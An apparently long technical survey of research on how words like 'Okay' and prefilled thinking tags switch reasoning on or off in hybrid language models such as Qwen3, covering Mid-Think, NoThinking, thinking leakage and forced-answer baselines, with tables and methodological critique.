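In Olmo, the word also has to come early to improve accuracy. Wang and colleagues inserted "Okay" at the start of different paragraphs in the model's responses. In the first or second paragraph, it raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 38% to 69–71%. In the third to sixth, it lowered accuracy to 23–30%. "Okay" initially moved the hidden states towards synthetic reasoning in every position, but from the third paragraph on, the shift soon faded.

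## "Okay" after an empty thinking block: switching reasoning back on in hybrid models

A hybrid reasoning model can reason in a thinking block before it answers, or answer directly. In Alibaba's Qwen3 models, the chat template turns thinking off by forcing the response to begin with an empty thinking block: an opening tag, a blank line, a closing tag and another blank line. In *Mid-Think*, Wang Yang and colleagues added the word "Okay" after this empty block. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME rose from 21.3% to 55.3%, two thirds of the way to the 71.6% it reaches with thinking on.

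The empty block works as a switch because Alibaba trained the models to treat it as one. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba first trained the largest models to reason at length and later fine-tuned them on a mixture of responses with and without reasoning. A flag in each request indicated which kind to produce. Direct responses kept an empty thinking block so that both kinds had the same format. The smaller models, including Qwen3-8B, learned both modes from the larger ones through fine-tuning and distillation, as *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains. Qwen3-8B therefore has a clear signal for which style to use, which the R1-distilled models lacked, according to Nguyen and colleagues.

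### Five ways to begin a response

Yang and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B with five openings. Each cell shows the accuracy and the total count of "wait" in the responses. The AIME problems are from the 2022 to 2024 contests.

| Opening | MATH-500 | AIME | GPQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Empty thinking block (thinking off) | 83.2% / 2,082 | 21.3% / 447 | 37.5% / 459 |
| Opening tag, then "Okay" (thinking on) | 94.6% / 81,367 | 71.6% / 40,342 | 60.9% / 71,817 |
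| Empty thinking block, then "Okay" | 92.3% / 33,724 | 55.3% / 19,360 | 47.3% / 56,177 |
| "Okay" with no tag | 94.1% / 80,272 | 72.7% / 40,407 | 59.3% / 71,914 |
| A tag with the word "reason", then "Okay" | 94.0% / 81,075 | 72.7% / 38,067 | 56.6% / 66,105 |

The most informative comparison is between the empty block alone and the empty block with "Okay", because they differ by only one word. Adding "Okay" multiplied the number of "waits" by 16 on MATH-500, by 43 on AIME and by 122 on GPQA.

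More "waits" did not always mean more right answers. On GPQA, "Okay" restored 78% of the "waits" that disappear when thinking is off, but only 42% of the lost accuracy. On MATH-500, it restored 40% of the "waits" and 80% of the accuracy. Even the 42% is doubtful, because *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang et al.) reports 47.9% accuracy for the same model on GPQA Diamond with thinking off, ten points more than the table gives. Against that baseline, the 47.3% with "Okay" would be no gain.

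The two formats without the usual tags show that the model can reason fully without an opening tag when "Okay" is there, but not that "Okay" is responsible. Qwen3-8B thinks by default and writes the opening tag itself if the template adds nothing, so it might have reasoned just as much if given neither a tag nor "Okay".

The table also has no condition in which a different first word follows the opening tag. With thinking on, the tag and "Okay" always appear together, so these results can't separate their effects. Lin and colleagues made that comparison by forcing "To" after the opening tag, but they used R1-distilled models. Running Qwen3-8B with the opening tag and "To" would show whether the tag can start long reasoning without "Okay".

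### A word the model would almost never choose there

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, measured how much the two modes differ at each token. They took responses that three Qwen3 models had written with thinking off, and computed the next-token probabilities for the same text with thinking on and off. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities was between 17 and 20 at the first token, but averaged 0.02 to 0.03 at later ones.

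We can turn the first figure into a rough probability. Let p be the probabilities with thinking on and m those with thinking off. If a model with thinking on almost always begins with "Okay", that word accounts for nearly all of the divergence:

$$D(p \,\|\, m) \approx \ln \frac{1}{m_{\text{Okay}}}$$

A divergence of 17 then means that the probability of "Okay" after an empty block is about 1 in 24 million, and a divergence of 20 means about 1 in 485 million. The model would therefore almost never write "Okay" here without being forced to.

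The same measurements make it less surprising that one word can undo much of the effect of turning thinking off. The two modes differ as much at the first token as over several hundred later tokens combined. The later differences are probably small because the text is already a direct solution by then, and the model tends to continue in that style even with thinking on.

### Where the attention goes

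To find out which parts of the opening matter, Yang and colleagues measured the attention from the generated tokens to each token in the opening. They averaged the attention weights over all layers and all attention heads (the separate attention calculations within each layer), then divided the result for a suspected trigger by the average for the other tokens in the prompt.

With thinking off, the blank line after the closing tag received 5.27 times the average attention. With thinking on, "Okay" received 3.18 times the average. When the opening contained both, the blank line received 3.08 times the average and "Okay" 2.10 times. Yang and colleagues conclude that "Okay" starts reasoning and the blank line suppresses it.

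The ratios alone can't support that conclusion, since either the blank line or "Okay" could be an attention sink. Each is also the last token of its opening, so its position may attract attention whatever the token is. When both are present, the blank line receives more attention, yet the model's accuracy on MATH-500 is much closer to its accuracy with thinking on.

Zhu and colleagues provide causal evidence that the empty block affects the model's predictions. They stopped Qwen3-8B from attending to the block's four tokens while it processed responses written with thinking off, and checked whether its predictions moved closer to those it makes with thinking on. After the first token, blocking attention in every head removed 89% of the divergence between the two modes' predictions, compared with 93% for deleting the block. Blocking only the 5% of heads that attended most to the block removed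 72%, while blocking a random 5% removed 3%.

Only seven of the model's 1,152 heads gave the block at least 10% of their attention, and about 90% of the heads gave it less than 1%. An average over all heads mixes the few that matter with many that don't. Zhu and colleagues blocked all four tokens together, so their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the blank line. It also doesn't test "Okay". The closest evidence on the effect of that word is the blocking experiment by Liu and colleagues in the R1-distilled models.

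### "We" in place of "Okay"

If "Okay" gets its effect from training, a model trained on reasoning that begins differently should respond to a different word. DASD-4B-Thinking is such a model. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) made it by training Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on 448,000 examples, with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the teacher (*Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning*). It comes from the Qwen3 family, but its reasoning begins with "We need".

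Yang and colleagues found that in DASD-4B-Thinking, later tokens attended most to "We" rather than "Okay". They then forced "We" after an empty thinking block in both models. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500 and mean length in tokens.

| Opening | Qwen3-8B | DASD-4B-Thinking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Empty thinking block | 83.2% / 1,013 | 82.4% / 2,219 |
| Empty thinking block, then "We" | 82.2% / 1,104 | 88.8% / 2,796 |
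| Empty thinking block, then "Okay" | 92.3% / 2,753 | not reported |
| Thinking on | 94.6% / 5,557 | 90.8% / 3,516 |

Adding "We" after an empty thinking block recovers about three quarters of the accuracy that DASD-4B-Thinking loses with the empty block alone, but none of the accuracy that Qwen3-8B loses. The Qwen3-8B result rules out the explanation that any extra word after the block disrupts the template and restarts reasoning.

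This is the paper's best evidence that a trigger word comes from training text and not from the design of the network. But the comparison lacks a result for DASD-4B-Thinking with "Okay". The model might respond to that word as well, perhaps because of reasoning text in its Qwen3 parent's training data, in which case "We" would be an additional trigger and not a replacement. The two models also differ in size and in much of their later training. Retraining Olmo with "chicken" in place of "okay" was a cleaner test because only the word changed.

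### A setting between thinking and not thinking

Yang and colleagues turned the combination into a method, also called Mid-Think, that needs no training. The response begins with an empty thinking block, then a made-up tag, such as one containing the word "reason", and then "Okay". The model reasons inside the new tag and then answers. Tags with "begin" and "less think" gave similar results, so the exact label matters little.

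The next table shows accuracy and mean length in tokens. The last column gives the share of the accuracy gap between thinking off and thinking on that Mid-Think closes.

| Model and test | Thinking off | Mid-Think | Thinking on | Gap closed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-14B, MATH-500 | 86.3% / 899 | 92.1% / 2,590 | 94.4% / 4,904 | 72% |
| Qwen3-14B, AIME | 22.9% / 4,085 | 58.7% / 10,862 | 74.4% / 15,792 | 70% |
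| Qwen3-14B, GPQA | 39.4% / 1,211 | 53.9% / 1,763 | 63.1% / 7,799 | 61% |
| Qwen3-14B, LiveCodeBench | 46.8% / 509 | 62.7% / 2,147 | 72.3% / 8,959 | 62% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, MATH-500 | 87.2% / 898 | 92.0% / 3,007 | 94.0% / 5,099 | 71% |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning, MATH-500 | 75.6% / 1,047 | 89.4% / 3,333 | 90.6% / 4,031 | 92% |
| R1-distilled Llama 8B, MATH-500 | 60.8% / 1,045 | 72.6% / 2,062 | 85.6% / 4,345 | 48% |
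| R1-distilled Qwen 7B, MATH-500 | 68.2% / 718 | 74.6% / 1,655 | 86.8% / 3,957 | 34% |

Mid-Think works least well in the two R1-distilled models. Yang and colleagues suggest that the closing tag and blank line influence the R1-distilled Qwen model more strongly, but they publish attention ratios only for Qwen3-8B, so this is a guess. The lack of a built-in switch can't be the whole reason, because Microsoft's Phi-4-mini-reasoning also lacks one and Mid-Think closes almost all of that model's gap.

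A shorter response is useful only if it beats other ways of saving tokens. One comparison in the paper is to let the model finish its reasoning, keep only the first part, close the thinking block and ask for the answer. This saves no tokens in practice, because the model has already generated all of its reasoning. Keeping 40% of Qwen3-14B's reasoning on MATH-500 gives 92.2% accuracy with 2,473 tokens, about the same as Mid-Think. On AIME, keeping 60% gives 57.6% accuracy with 10,487 tokens, again very close to Mid-Think.

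Mid-Think is clearly ahead only on GPQA, where it scores 53.9% and shortened reasoning scores 41.5% with nearly the same number of tokens. But shortened reasoning does badly on GPQA at every length that Yang and colleagues tried. Even with 60% of the reasoning kept, accuracy is 47.4%, almost 16 points below that of the full reasoning. Mid-Think's lead on GPQA may therefore be due more to a weak baseline than to the method itself.

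Alibaba's own method of limiting reasoning works like budget forcing with a fixed number of tokens, except that the software also inserts a sentence that begins "Considering the limited time by the user" before the closing tag. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* notes that the models can answer from such incomplete reasoning without explicit training for it. With a limit of 5,000 tokens, Qwen3-14B scored 92.2% on MATH-500 and used 4,136 tokens on average. With Mid-Think, it scored 92.1% and used 37% fewer tokens. With a prompt that encouraged shorter responses, it scored 91.2% and used 3,131 tokens.

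A fixed limit cuts off reasoning on hard questions and leaves it as long as before on easy ones. With Mid-Think, the model ends its reasoning on its own. However, this comparison covers only one model and one test, and differences of a point are within the noise, since raising the limit from 3,000 to 4,000 tokens lowered accuracy by 0.4 points. Mid-Think also has only one intermediate setting, so users can't ask for slightly more or less reasoning, as Lin and colleagues could with their steering vector. Users also have to know the model's trigger word in advance.

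### Training with the intermediate setting

Yang and colleagues also used Mid-Think during reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3-8B on 5,000 mathematics problems, and separately on 5,000 science problems, with thinking on, thinking off or the Mid-Think opening. They then tested the trained models in the ordinary modes. The last column includes the mean length in tokens.

| Mode during training | AIME, thinking on | GPQA, thinking on | MATH-500, thinking on | AIME, thinking off |
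| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No further training | 71.6% | 60.9% | 94.6% | 21.3% / 4,520 |
| Thinking on | 69.8% | 58.5% | 93.6% | 19.3% / 7,624 |
| Thinking off | 72.0% | 59.6% | 93.6% | 62.9% / 13,591 |
| Mid-Think | 72.4% | 61.1% | 94.1% | 27.6% / 7,114 |

The abstract reports that Mid-Think raises the final accuracy on AIME from 69.8% to 72.4% and cuts training time by about 15%, from 54 hours to 46. The 69.8% comes from training with thinking on, and is lower than the model's score before that training. Compared with the original model, Mid-Think gains 0.8 points on AIME, less than one of the 90 problems, and loses half a point on MATH-500. Mid-Think does save time, but these figures don't show that the training made Qwen3-8B noticeably better.

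Training with thinking on may have done badly because it limited responses to 16,384 tokens, while the untrained model averaged 16,847 on AIME. If many training responses hit the limit before reaching an answer, the model would have learned to reason less, and its AIME responses did shrink to 13,330 tokens. Mid-Think's shorter responses would have fit within the limit more easily.

The largest change in the table is in the model trained with thinking off. It started to reason at length in that mode, which is supposed to prevent such reasoning. Its accuracy in that mode tripled, but so did the length of its responses, and the number of "waits" rose from 447 to 11,936.

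### Why the two modes leak into each other

Researchers call this thinking leakage. Zhu and colleagues deliberately produced it by training Qwen3-8B on mathematics with thinking off. Accuracy on AIME rose from 17% to 43%, and responses grew from about 2,700 tokens to 7,200. To see how much of the gain came from the existing thinking mode, they identified eight directions in each layer's hidden states that separate the two modes. When they reset the trained model's values along these directions to those of the original model, 75% of the gain disappeared. Resetting eight other directions along which the hidden states vary a lot removed 22% of the gain.

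They also exaggerated the effect of the training by multiplying the change it had made to the model's weights. At three times the original change, about half of the responses contained the closing tag of a thinking block that the model had never opened. Across all the exaggerated versions, the tag typically came 91% of the way through the response, almost exactly where it comes with thinking on. Accuracy reached 72%, just under the original model's 74% with thinking on.

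In *Thinking Leakage*, Liu and Honavar (2026) found the same dependence in three hybrid models with three training methods. They reversed each trained model's shift along a single direction, the difference between the average hidden states in thinking and non-thinking modes. This removed 42–79% of the gain in the nine trained models that had both improved and moved towards thinking. Pushing the untrained models along the same direction gave 92–110% of the best gain from training. The gain that remains after the reversal isn't necessarily new ability, because one direction may not capture everything that thinking involves.

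Reinforcement learning causes this leakage even though it rewards only correct answers. Zhu and colleagues found that, among several responses to the same question, the correct ones resembled thinking slightly more than the wrong ones. A single training step with the real rewards moved the model's hidden states towards thinking, but a step with the rewards shuffled among the responses did not.

The modes overlap even before any such training, probably because one set of weights learns both. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 80,000 examples with reasoning, without reasoning, or with a mixture of both. With thinking off, the model trained on the mixture averaged 2,971 tokens on MATH-500 and scored 77.4%, while the model trained only on direct answers averaged 430 tokens and scored 53.1%.

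Four changes to the training data or its order made responses with thinking off shorter:

- more examples, up to 140,000
- different questions for the two modes, instead of both kinds of response to each question
- a larger share of direct answers
- training on reasoning alone before training on the mixture

With 20,000 examples, the last change cut the average length on MATH-500 from 2,214 tokens to 870. Wang and colleagues suggest that reasoning examples dominate training when a model has to learn at the same time how to reason and when to reason. They call this the interference hypothesis and say they have not tested it.

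The final recipe used 140,000 examples and trained the model on reasoning first. With thinking off, it reduced the average response on MATH-500 from 1,086 tokens to 586 and the number of words such as "wait" from 5,917 to 522, while accuracy stayed at about 63%. On MMLU-STEM, a set of multiple-choice science and mathematics questions, it also halved the length, but accuracy fell from 81.0% to 60.6%. Some of the accuracy with thinking off had evidently depended on the leakage.

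Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Lock Expert*, tried to separate the two modes inside the network. Each layer of a language model has an attention part and a feed-forward part, which processes each token on its own. They gave every layer two feed-forward parts, one for each mode, and kept the attention shared. With thinking off, a Qwen3-4B model trained this way used words such as "wait" 0.35 times per AIME24 answer, compared with 6.01 times after ordinary training on the same data, and its accuracy was 44.7% instead of 35.3%. This supports the idea that shared weights cause part of the leakage. The model's answers were still long for a mode meant to answer directly, averaging 4,101 tokens.

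## "Okay, I think I have finished thinking": the same first word used to stop reasoning

"Okay" restarts reasoning in Qwen3-8B when it follows an empty thinking block. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2025) uses the same word to stop reasoning. Its method, NoThinking, prefills the opening tag, the sentence "Okay, I think I have finished thinking." and the closing tag, so the model continues from a thinking block that has already ended. This method would fail if "Okay" alone were enough to trigger long reasoning.

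It worked in their main model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. The model still wrote out its working, but as an ordinary solution after the closed block. One AIME24 problem gives two numbers x and y, both greater than 1, with

$$\log_x(y^x) = \log_y(x^{4y}) = 10$$

and asks for xy. If a stands for log_x(y), the equations become xa = 10 and 4y/a = 10. Multiplying them gives 4xy = 100, so xy = 25. With normal thinking, the model reached 25 fairly early, doubted it, tried x = y = 5, estimated a numerically as about 6.52 and finally came back to 25, using 6,099 tokens in all. The NoThinking response took 373.

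The prefilled sentence may not account for the whole effect, because the prompts in this example also differed. The normal prompt included instructions to think carefully and reason step by step, while the NoThinking prompt included instructions to write the answer "directly".

### Accuracy and tokens without the thinking block

Two of the seven tests Ma and colleagues used, MiniF2F and ProofNet, require the model to write mathematical proofs that a computer can check. On these two, NoThinking did about as well as normal thinking and used 3.3 to 3.7 times fewer tokens. With normal thinking, the model solved only about 35% of MiniF2F and 6% of ProofNet, so there was little accuracy to lose, at least on ProofNet.

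On the other five tests (AIME24, AIME25, AMC 2023, OlympiadBench and LiveCodeBench), a single NoThinking response was less accurate than a single normal one. The gap narrowed as the model drew more samples and had closed by the largest number tried, which was 16 or 64 depending on the test. Across all seven tests, NoThinking used 2.0 to 5.1 times fewer tokens.

Ma and colleagues also used budget forcing to compare normal thinking with NoThinking under similar token limits. With about 700 tokens on AMC 2023, NoThinking scored 51.3% and normal thinking 28.9%. With limits of around 3,500 tokens, normal thinking scored higher on single responses. The table compares the two when the model draws many samples, with normal thinking first in each cell and NoThinking second.

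| Test | Token limit | pass@k | Majority vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME24 | 3,500 | 73.3% / 77.3% | 43.3% / 46.7% |
| AIME25 | 3,500 | 40.0% / 53.7% | 30.0% / 33.3% |
| AMC 2023 | 2,400 | 92.5% / 95.0% | 77.5% / 77.5% |
| OlympiadBench | 3,000 | 69.4% / 71.2% | 59.1% / 55.5% |

NoThinking leads on pass@k everywhere, but a user without an answer key has to choose among the samples, and little of the lead remains with majority voting. On the two AIME tests, the remaining lead is one problem out of 30. The token limit also favours NoThinking, because its shorter solutions are cut off less often.

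### Why it catches up over many samples

Ma and colleagues looked for the reason in the variety of the answers. For each question they computed the entropy

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

where pᵢ is the share of samples that gave answer i. H is zero if every sample agrees and grows as the answers spread out. Neither method had consistently higher entropy. Ma and colleagues report that entropy varied less from question to question with NoThinking, and suggest that this steadier variety helps. It did vary less on AIME25, with a standard deviation of 1.37 against 2.06 at the higher limit. On OlympiadBench the two methods were practically identical, and NoThinking still had the higher pass@k there. Ma and colleagues accept that diversity is only part of the explanation.

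Drawing more samples can by itself explain some of the catching up. Suppose one response is right 60% of the time with thinking and 40% without. With eight independent samples, the chance of at least one right answer is 99.9% with thinking and 98.3% without, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to less than two. This doesn't explain overtaking, but the token limit could. If a problem always takes more than 3,500 tokens of normal reasoning, every sample with thinking stops too early, and drawing more won't help much.

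But the arithmetic applies to any model, and an ordinary Qwen model of the same size, with no reasoning training, did not catch up on AIME24, AIME25 or LiveCodeBench. The distilled model therefore seems to have gained an ability it can use without a long thinking block. Catching up also depends on size, since the 7B distilled model had still not caught up on the AIME problems after 64 samples.

### QwQ-32B starts thinking again

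Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When Can Large Reasoning Models Save Thinking?*, prefilled the same closed block in QwQ-32B, which Alibaba trained with reinforcement learning. They read all 1,819 responses and found three behaviours:

- No thinking: the model gives its answer at once. Asked how far James runs in a week if he does three 60-metre sprints three times a week, it replied only that the final answer is 540.
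- Explicit thinking: the model reasons again after the closed block, then writes a second closing tag before its answer.
- Implicit thinking: the model reasons again but never writes a second tag. In a problem about Ryan's flowers it multiplied 2 by 15 to get 30, wrote "But wait", and subtracted the 5 that did not grow.

The table gives accuracy and mean length in tokens. The last column is for the same questions with normal thinking.

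| Test | Behaviour | Questions | With the closed block | Normal thinking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | No thinking | 948 | 37.8% / 35 | 94.1% / 5,049 |
| GSM8K | Explicit | 296 | 96.4% / 3,505 | 95.6% / 5,197 |
| GSM8K | Implicit | 75 | 92.0% / 4,037 | 94.7% / 7,583 |
| MATH-500 | No thinking | 118 | 52.5% / 29 | 99.2% / 5,714 |
| MATH-500 | Explicit | 379 | 97.6% / 9,296 | 95.8% / 10,788 |
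| MATH-500 | Implicit | 3 | 100% / 710 | 100% / 3,965 |

The closed block lowered overall accuracy far more on the easier test, GSM8K, where it fell from 94.3% to 53.3%. On MATH-500, where the model usually reasoned despite the sentence, accuracy fell only from 96.6% to 87.0%.

The direct answers had low accuracy largely because of the prompt. Zhu and colleagues told the model to give its final answer immediately after the phrase "The final answer is", and its responses of about 30 tokens left no room for working. The distilled model in Ma's experiments wrote a worked solution after "Okay, I think I have finished thinking", so the two results measure different things. Many of QwQ's wrong answers were close, so it apparently did part of the calculation without writing it down. For example, when asked for the point that a curve passes through at t = 2, it gave (15, −23) instead of (15, −29).

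Zhu and colleagues point out that explicit thinking was slightly more accurate than normal thinking. The difference is two questions on GSM8K and seven on MATH-500, from one run each, so it could easily be due to chance. The reduction in tokens, about a third on GSM8K and 14% on MATH-500, is better supported.

On MATH-500, the model resumed reasoning where it needed to, but only to some extent. The questions on which it explicitly resumed reasoning normally take almost twice as many tokens as those it answered directly. On GSM8K, the two groups normally take about the same number of tokens, and the model gave 590 wrong direct answers, mostly to questions it gets right with normal thinking.

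### Confidence in closing the block

To see whether they could predict what the model would do next, Zhu and colleagues ran it on the prefilled text up to the full stop after "thinking" and recorded the probability it assigned to the closing tag. The tag was always the most likely next token, with an average probability of 78.0% on questions the model went on to answer directly, 70.9% before implicit thinking and 70.1% before explicit thinking. Among the direct answers, higher confidence also went with higher accuracy.

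This fits the idea that the model resumes reasoning when the block closes too soon, but the evidence is weak. On GSM8K, the average probability of the tag was 78.6% for direct answers and 73.5% for explicit thinking, and averages don't show how much the two groups overlap. The probability also can't be the cause, because the tag comes next whatever the model predicts.

Just before the first new token, the model also attended more to the prefilled sentence when it was about to answer directly, and more to the user's part of the prompt when it was about to reason. The token with the most attention was the word "user" near the start of the string, but that part of the result is hard to interpret because the word is in a likely place for an attention sink. All of this is correlational, since Zhu and colleagues did not change the attention to see whether the behaviour also changed.

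### When a closing tag fails to close anything

Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026) made such a change in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*. They studied a common way to save tokens, which is to insert the closing tag once a model seems to have its answer. One method they used, DEER, prompts the model for a trial answer whenever it writes "Wait" and stops if the model is confident enough. The other, DynaSoR, prompts for an answer every 256 tokens and stops after three matching answers.

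Sometimes a model kept reasoning after the inserted tag and later wrote another one. Averaged over five tests, this happened in 34% of QwQ-32B's responses with DEER and 23% with DynaSoR. For the 14B R1-distilled model, it happened in 16% with DEER and 28% with DynaSoR. The rates were below 3% for the 1.5B distilled model and Qwen3-14B. It never happened when a model had written the first tag itself.

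The text between the two tags looks like the reasoning that the early stop removed. It contains nearly all the "waits", and it tends to be longer when the stop saved more tokens (a correlation of 0.67). In the 14B distilled model on MATH-500, a second tag rarely appeared when DEER had removed less than a fifth of the reasoning, but appeared about 40% of the time when DEER had removed more than nine tenths.

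Koh and colleagues suspected that the model attended too little to the inserted tag when generating later tokens. They added a constant α to the tag's attention score in every head and layer while the model wrote its answer. Because attention weights are proportional to eˢ, where s is the score, α = 4 multiplies the tag's weight by about 55 relative to every other token. The table compares this method with simpler changes, all tested on the 14B distilled model with DEER.

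| Change | Accuracy | Responses with a second tag | Tokens after the first tag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 73.3% | 16.3% | 1,252 |
| More attention to the tag (α = 4) | 75.1% | 3.8% | 667 |
| Two closing tags in a row | 73.3% | 4.4% | 761 |
| A sentence before the tag announcing the final answer | 74.6% | 0.1% | 444 |
| No second tag allowed | 69.4% | 0% | 2,189 |

Raising attention to the opening tag, or to a token ten places before the closing tag, brought no clear improvement, so the effect is specific to the closing tag. Forbidding a second tag made responses longer, which suggests the model needs a way to mark the end of its reasoning. The most effective change was a plain sentence, much like the one in NoThinking.

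Stopping the extra reasoning lowered accuracy. Increasing the model's attention to the tag reduced accuracy from 91.9% to 79.8% on the 99 MATH-500 responses that had continued past it. DynaSoR, which stops reasoning earlier, reduced the model's average accuracy over the five tests from 74.0% to 70.0%. Both methods also lowered accuracy in QwQ-32B, where second tags remained common.

### Measuring the reasoning that remains

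A model can reason without any tags at all, in the text of its answer. Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, measured this in six models with thinking switched off or, in Gemini-3-Flash, set to minimal. They used three measures:

1. The empty-thinking rate is the share of responses that contain a readable final answer and nothing else.
2. Question–pre-answer relevance compares the question with the text before the answer. An embedding model turns each into a list of numbers, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them. A response with no such text scores zero.
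3. The explicit inference rate is the share of responses in which GPT-5.5, acting as judge, finds at least one step of inference, such as a calculation or the elimination of an option. Restating the question or asserting a fact does not count.

Relevance is the least informative of the three. In one example, the empty phrase "The correct answer is:" still scored 0.31. The judge's decisions are more reliable. On 600 responses, they matched those of five human annotators 98.8% of the time on average.

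Lei and colleagues then added the instruction "Give the final answer directly without any reasoning." Each cell shows the result with thinking off, followed by the result with thinking off and this instruction added.

| Type of question | Tests | Explicit inference rate | Relevance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes or no | BoolQ, StrategyQA | 5.2% / 0.1% | 0.047 / 0.001 |
| Multiple choice | MMLU, MMLU-Pro | 45.6% / 5.4% | 0.406 / 0.045 |
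| Open | GSM8K, MATH | 99.7% / 62.0% | 0.854 / 0.546 |

Lei and colleagues call this persistence "thinking inertia". The 62.0% is better evidence of it than the 99.7%, because those responses contain reasoning that the prompt had ruled out. For the 99.7%, the prompt with thinking off only asked for the answer in a box, so a model could show its working without disobeying.

The open questions are also all mathematics, so the subject could matter as much as the format. To separate the two effects, Lei and colleagues rewrote numerical multiple-choice questions as open questions and as proposed answers to confirm or reject, then gave all three versions to Qwen3-32B with thinking off. The explicit inference rate was 36.9% when the model only had to confirm or reject an answer, 87.0% with multiple choice and 90.1% with open questions. Giving the model one answer to check greatly lowered the rate,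 but giving it several to choose from made almost no difference on these questions, so the wide gap between multiple-choice and open questions in the table probably has more to do with subject than format.

### What a direct answer costs

On open questions, the instruction to answer directly lowered accuracy by about 15 points on average in the five models that can switch thinking off completely, but the results were sharply divided. The table shows the change in accuracy, in points, and the share of responses that contained only an answer.

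| Model | GSM8K | MATH |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.1 / 0% | +0.5 / 2% |
| Qwen3-32B | −49.0 / 93% | −6.2 / 27% |
| Qwen3-235B | +0.9 / 1% | −1.8 / 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −25.1 / 87% | −16.9 / 61% |
| GPT-5.4 | −22.7 / 100% | −28.5 / 100% |

Only the models that obeyed the instruction lost more than a little accuracy. On yes-or-no questions, however, all five models obeyed and their accuracy hardly changed.

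Lei and colleagues also forced models to answer by prefilling "The answer is" and the beginning of an answer box. The average accuracy of four models fell from 83.9% to 74.7% on yes-or-no questions, from 77.7% to 59.9% on multiple choice and from 83.8% to 32.8% on open questions. They graded only the first box, although 17% of the responses to open questions later gave a different answer in another box. When asked whether a crab could stretch out on a king-sized mattress, Qwen3-235B filled in "yes", then compared the sizes and corrected its answer to "no".

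More than a quarter of DeepSeek's first boxed answers on yes-or-no questions were empty or unreadable, and these formatting failures account for much of the average drop on those questions. The three Qwen models had almost no such failures and still averaged only 31% on open questions, so most of the drop on open questions is not due to formatting.

The effect of the answer prefix depends heavily on where it is placed. When Lei and colleagues put it in the user's message, Qwen3-32B treated it as part of the request and worked out the answer first. It scored 93.6% on GSM8K, about the same as the 93.4% it scored with thinking off and no prefix. When they put the prefix in the model's own response, the model had no room to work out the answer before giving it.

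### How much "Okay" contributes

When "Okay" was followed by "I think I have finished thinking" and the closing tag, the distilled 32B model wrote a short, direct solution, although every later token could still attend to "Okay". Liu and colleagues had found that both the opening and the text after it influence length, and here the later text counteracts the effect of "Okay". The tag's position also matters, since Qwen3-8B reasons at length when "Okay" comes after a closed block.

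QwQ-32B's habit of starting to reason again after this sentence probably comes from its training rather than from the word "Okay". Koh and colleagues also gave the models a thinking block containing only blank lines, and QwQ-32B still started again, writing a second closing tag in 58% of its responses on MATH-500. Its average over five tests was 60%, compared with 3% for the 1.5B distilled model and zero for the 14B distilled model and Qwen3-14B.

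"Okay" could still have some effect. With "Okay, I think I have finished thinking." in the block, QwQ-32B wrote a second tag on 76% of the MATH-500 questions, more often than with the blank block. But the two rates can't be fairly compared, because Zhu prompted the model to answer immediately and Koh prompted it to reason step by step. Testing "I think I have finished thinking." with and without "Okay" in front, under the same prompt, would isolate the word's effect.

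## Forcing an immediate answer to see what reasoning changes

A model that answers correctly after long reasoning might have given the same answer without it. To find out, experimenters force an immediate answer by prefilling text such as "The answer is", as in *Thinking Inertia*, and compare it with the answer the model gives after reasoning. The comparison can show which answers reasoning changes.

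For that purpose, average accuracy isn't enough. Here is an invented case with 100 questions:

| | Right after reasoning | Wrong after reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forced answer right | 45 | 15 |
| Forced answer wrong | 15 | 25 |

Accuracy is 60% with or without reasoning, yet 30 answers went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The model may also have swapped one wrong answer for another on the 25 questions it got wrong both times. Some of these changes could be due to chance, since a model that samples its tokens can give different answers to the same question even when it reasons both times. A careful comparison therefore also needs to measure how often answers differ between two runs with reasoning.

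### Requesting a direct answer or forcing one

The simplest way to get an answer without reasoning is to ask for one, but models often reason anyway. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, looked at 20 published comparisons and found that in 16 of them nothing stopped the model from writing out its working. They then tested 29 open-weight models, with any reasoning mode switched off, in three conditions:

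- Chain of thought: the prompt includes "Let's think step by step."
- Requested answer: the prompt asks for only the final answer, without any working.
- Forced answer: the experimenters prefill the opening of an answer box and let the model add at most 16 tokens.

On GSM8K and MATH-500, 43% of the requested answers were longer than 16 tokens, and about two thirds of these long answers contained a real step of reasoning. On MATH-500, the long answers were right 38.0% of the time, compared with 17.7% for forced answers and 46.9% for answers with a chain of thought on the same questions. The requested baseline therefore already includes much of the benefit of reasoning that it is meant to help measure.

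The effect was large in Alibaba's commercial model Qwen4-Max. On 398 MATH-500 problems with numerical answers, a chain of thought improved its accuracy by 2.7 points over requested answers and by 16.0 points over forced ones. 79% of the requested answers were long. If those had the full benefit of reasoning and the short ones had none, the gain over requested answers would be 21% of 16.0, or 3.4 points, close to the measured 2.7.

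Models differ in how often they reason even when asked to answer immediately, so the baseline also affects comparisons between them. On each of three tests, switching the baseline from requested to forced answers changed which model gained more from a chain of thought in about one pair in five. On MATH-500, the common claim that larger models gain more held in seven of eight model series with requested answers, but in only four with forced answers.

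Forced answers depended much less on the prompt. Ariel and colleagues tried six ways of asking for the answer on GSM8K, and the accuracy of forced answers stayed between 22.8% and 25.1%. When the request didn't mention working, every model's answers ran long. Even when the prompt forbade working "under any circumstances", a third of them did.

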